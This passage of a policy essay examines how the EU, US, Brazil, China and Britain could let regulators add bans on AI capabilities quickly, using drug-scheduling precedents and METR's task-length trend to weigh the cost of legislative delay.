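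A 2017 EU directive lets the Commission extend a criminal prohibition by delegated act. The Commission can add new psychoactive substances to the EU's legal definition of a drug, and member states must then punish people who traffic in them. Legislators set the criteria themselves. The Commission must have a scientific risk assessment, and must consider how widely the substance is used or could spread, and whether the harm to health is life-threatening.

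A power to ban any AI practice that undermines EU values would probably fail the treaty test, because it would leave the essential decision to the Commission. A narrower power might pass. For example, legislators could prohibit AI systems that give novices substantial help with biological weapons, and let the Commission update the tests that define "substantial". Legislators would then have made the value judgment themselves, leaving the Commission to decide a technical question.

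The Commission can also act faster against individual products. Under Article 93, it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a company that refuses can be fined. This is useful against one dangerous model, but it doesn't stop another developer from releasing a similar one.

### What American agencies can do

American agencies usually make binding rules by "notice and comment". An agency publishes a proposal, invites the public to respond, considers the responses and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. An agency can skip the comments if it has "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts read this exception narrowly.

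Two Supreme Court decisions make it risky for an agency to ban an AI capability under an older law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political significance. Banning a class of advanced models would almost certainly raise such a question. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

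The Federal Communications Commission was able to restrict calls with cloned voices quickly because it was interpreting an existing law. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Less than three weeks later, the agency ruled that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial" voice covered voices made by AI, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent. But in a 2025 case about junk faxes, the Supreme Court held that district courts need not follow the agency's interpretations of that law, so a judge could still rule that it doesn't cover AI voices.

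Neither doctrine stops Congress from giving an agency the power to add AI bans, but Congress would need to state that power clearly and supply a principle to guide its use, as it has for drugs.

Recent bills are more cautious. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in the U.S. Senate by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of covered systems, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. That requires the approval of both chambers and normally the president's signature, so changing the definition would be almost as hard as passing a new bill.

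Hawley and Blumenthal's arrangement protects Congress's authority, but it would make an outdated computing threshold slow to replace. The bill would at least put the subject before Congress regularly. The secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Sanders and Casar would write their ban on superintelligence into statute, and their summary mentions no power for the new department to add to the ban.

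### Regulators' powers elsewhere

Brazil came close to letting a regulator add bans. The first version of its AI bill, introduced in 2023, required the responsible authority to update the lists of high-risk systems and of "excessive-risk" systems, which would be prohibited. The authority first had to consult the public and study the likely effects, but it needed to find only one of several criteria satisfied. One criterion was large-scale use, so the bill, read literally, would have let the authority prohibit a system solely because it was widely used. The version that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 keeps the power to update the high-risk list but appears to leave new bans to legislators.

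China's regulators already issue binding prohibitions without a vote in the legislature. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect four months later, on 15 August. The rules include widely accepted bans, such as one on discrimination, but they also forbid content that endangers national security or undermines the state's authority. China's example shows that a regulator can keep pace with the technology, but it also shows why people elsewhere might hesitate to give a regulator that power.

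The closest American precedent is in export control. In January 2020, the Commerce Department restricted exports of certain software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. The restriction took effect on the day it was published, and officials took comments afterwards, because export rules are exempt from most of the usual rule-making procedure. Officials put the software in a temporary category that lasts a year unless they renew it, and they did renew it. This was a provisional listing of an AI capability but not a prohibition, since exporters could apply for a licence.

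No democracy with a list of banned AI practices seems to let a regulator add to the list on its own, so the best evidence on how such a power would work comes from drug control.

### How drug laws keep up

Chemists can change a molecule slightly and sell the result as a new, legal drug. In the early 1980s, American officials typically took six to twelve months to ban one through the normal procedure, and by then sellers could have moved on to another. In 1984, Congress created a faster procedure that lets the attorney general temporarily put a substance in the most restricted legal category if this is necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The attorney general has delegated this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

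The DEA can ban a drug temporarily on less evidence than a permanent ban requires. For a temporary ban, it must consider the pattern of abuse, its scale and the risk to public health. A permanent ban requires it to consider eight factors and obtain a scientific evaluation from the health department, which can block the ban. The DEA must give 30 days' notice of a temporary order, which lasts two years and can be extended by one. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress could delegate this power because the criteria placed meaningful limits on it.

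The DEA sometimes takes longer than the minimum. It announced a temporary ban on five synthetic cannabinoids in November 2010 and imposed it in March 2011. It moved faster against the whole family of substances related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, issuing the notice in December 2017 and the order 39 days later, in February 2018.

Britain introduced temporary class drug orders in 2011. Ministers can ban a substance for up to a year if people are misusing it, or are likely to, and the misuse could have harmful effects. They must first consult the government's expert advisers on drugs. The order takes effect at once but lapses unless both houses of Parliament approve it within 40 days. It restricts supply and manufacture but not simple possession.

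The EU's procedure is slower. In August 2019, its drug monitoring agency received the first formal report of isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid. The Commission adopted a delegated act to ban it in September 2020. Parliament and the Council then had time to object, and member states had six months to change their laws. The ban took close to two years to reach every country, though some had acted earlier on their own.

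Most temporary bans on drugs seem to become permanent. Britain's first temporary ban, on the ketamine-like drug methoxetamine, began in April 2012 and became permanent the following February. Later British temporary bans also became permanent. In the United States, the DEA temporarily banned two related stimulants, BZP and TFMPP, in 2002. BZP stayed banned, but the ban on TFMPP expired in 2004 after the health department did not support making it permanent.

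A high rate of permanent bans could mean that officials banned the right drugs, or that nobody wanted to be responsible for legalising one. The TFMPP case is encouraging because a different body had to agree before the ban could continue. If the agency that imposes a temporary ban also decides alone whether to keep it, the expiry date may do little.

Public opposition can also stop a temporary ban. In August 2016, the DEA announced that it would ban the main active chemicals in kratom, a plant that some people use to treat pain or opioid withdrawal. Users and members of Congress protested, and the DEA withdrew the plan six weeks later. The 30 days' notice gave opponents time to object before the ban took effect.

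Quick bans did not solve the problem, because sellers kept producing new substances. Britain eventually reversed the default with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which makes it an offence to supply almost any substance that affects the mind unless the law exempts it, as it does alcohol and medicines. Legislators may be tempted to do the same for AI if they find that developers can avoid each ban with a small redesign. That would do much more harm, because far more people use new software than have a legitimate need for an untested stimulant.

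### The pace of AI

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate for METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task, and a model counts as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. At that rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about eightfold in the eleven months between the Grok scandal and the ban on sexual images.

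| Procedure | Time taken | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| US temporary ban on fentanyl-related substances | 39 days from notice to order | 1.3 times |
| Veto period for an EU delegated act | 3 to 6 months | 1.8 to 3.2 times |
| EU ban on sexual images | 11 months from scandal to application | 8 times |
| US notice-and-comment rule, average of 16 | About 4 years | About 10,000 times |

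The last figure assumes that the trend continues for four years, which nobody can know. Among other things, the comparison also omits that nudifiers did not depend on long software tasks. They worked well enough to hurt people in 2019, and the ban would have covered them equally well a year earlier or later.

An eightfold increase in time horizon also does not correspond to any fixed amount of new ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

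The growth rate matters more than the task lengths for judging legal delays, and it also seems more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, ErnestScribbler could not test for the bias that would arise if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people.

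Performance on tests may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses METR's chart to estimate the length of tasks AI can complete 80% of the time, and compares the estimates with data from inside two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict, which weakens the argument about delay. A constant gap would not affect that argument, because both measures would still double at the same speed.

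AI also improves unevenly. METR asked models to design new tests for its researchers, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which experiments to run takes this kind of judgement, so automated AI research might advance more slowly than the software trend suggests.

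Delays in changing the list matter more when a ban is defined by a test score or an amount of computing, because that definition can be out of date before the ban takes effect. A ban on social scoring doesn't become obsolete when models improve, since it covers something people do to each other. For capabilities like automated AI research, a regulator therefore needs a quick way to change the definition, even if legislators still decide what to ban.

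### Making a fast ban acceptable

Legitimacy is the most serious objection to letting a regulator add bans. A ban can end a business or make someone a criminal, and people expect such decisions to be made by representatives they can vote out. Requiring later approval by the legislature answers much of this objection, but legislatures often do nothing, so it matters what happens when they don't act. In the EU, a delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, a new definition would not take effect unless Congress approved it. Under the British rule for drugs, a ban starts immediately but lapses if Parliament doesn't approve it.

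The British arrangement suits a provisional listing best because it protects people while legislators consider the evidence, then ends the ban unless they vote to keep it. But a government with a secure majority can usually get approval, as British governments have with drugs. In a divided legislature like the US Congress, opponents could end a well-founded ban by delaying the vote.

Fast bans also make the law harder to predict. A company might spend a billion dollars training a model and then learn that it can't sell the model. Published criteria reduce the uncertainty, especially if they name the test and the score that would trigger a ban. Advance notice also helps, though a month's warning would give a reckless developer time to release a model's trained parameters, which nobody could then recall. Legislators could deal with this by freezing new releases during the notice period.

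Lighter penalties would make sense while a ban is provisional. Britain does not punish possession of a drug under a temporary order, because the evidence is still incomplete. An AI law could similarly forbid companies to release a system with the listed capability but let them keep it for supervised testing. It could also reserve the largest fines for violations of permanent bans.

Temporary bans can become permanent. The American ban on MDMA (ecstasy) began as an emergency order in 1985, when some psychotherapists were using the drug with patients. An administrative judge recommended a less restrictive category that would have allowed medical use, but the DEA rejected the advice, and the strict ban remains. Researchers did not complete large trials of MDMA as a treatment until the 2020s, and in 2024 the FDA declined to approve it. The ban made research much harder, though nobody can say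 whether earlier studies would have supported medical use.

Expiry dates do not always end temporary bans. The DEA's order on fentanyl-related substances was due to end in 2020, but Congress extended it repeatedly and made the ban permanent in July 2025. Because the order covered a whole chemical family, it included substances that nobody had tested, and government scientists later found that some had little or no opioid effect. For AI, an expiry date would be more useful if the law limited the number of extensions and required new evidence for each one. An independent body should assess that evidence, as the TFMPP case suggests.

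Court review is the remaining safeguard, and American drug law is a poor model for it. Nobody can ask a court to review a temporary order directly. The Supreme Court noted in *Touby* that a defendant can still challenge the order when prosecuted, but then someone has to risk prison to find out whether the ban is lawful. An AI developer should be able to go to court as soon as the regulator announces a listing. The judge could decide within weeks whether the regulator had met the published criteria, without deciding whether the capability was dangerous, much as the court did in the Pfizer case.

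Even with these safeguards, an AI capability would be harder to identify than a banned drug. A laboratory can identify a banned molecule in an afternoon, while even METR's long assessment at Anthropic left room for disagreement. A regulator that started gathering evidence only when it became worried would lose most of the time that a fast procedure saved. It would need test results and incident reports from developers before it had any particular ban in mind.
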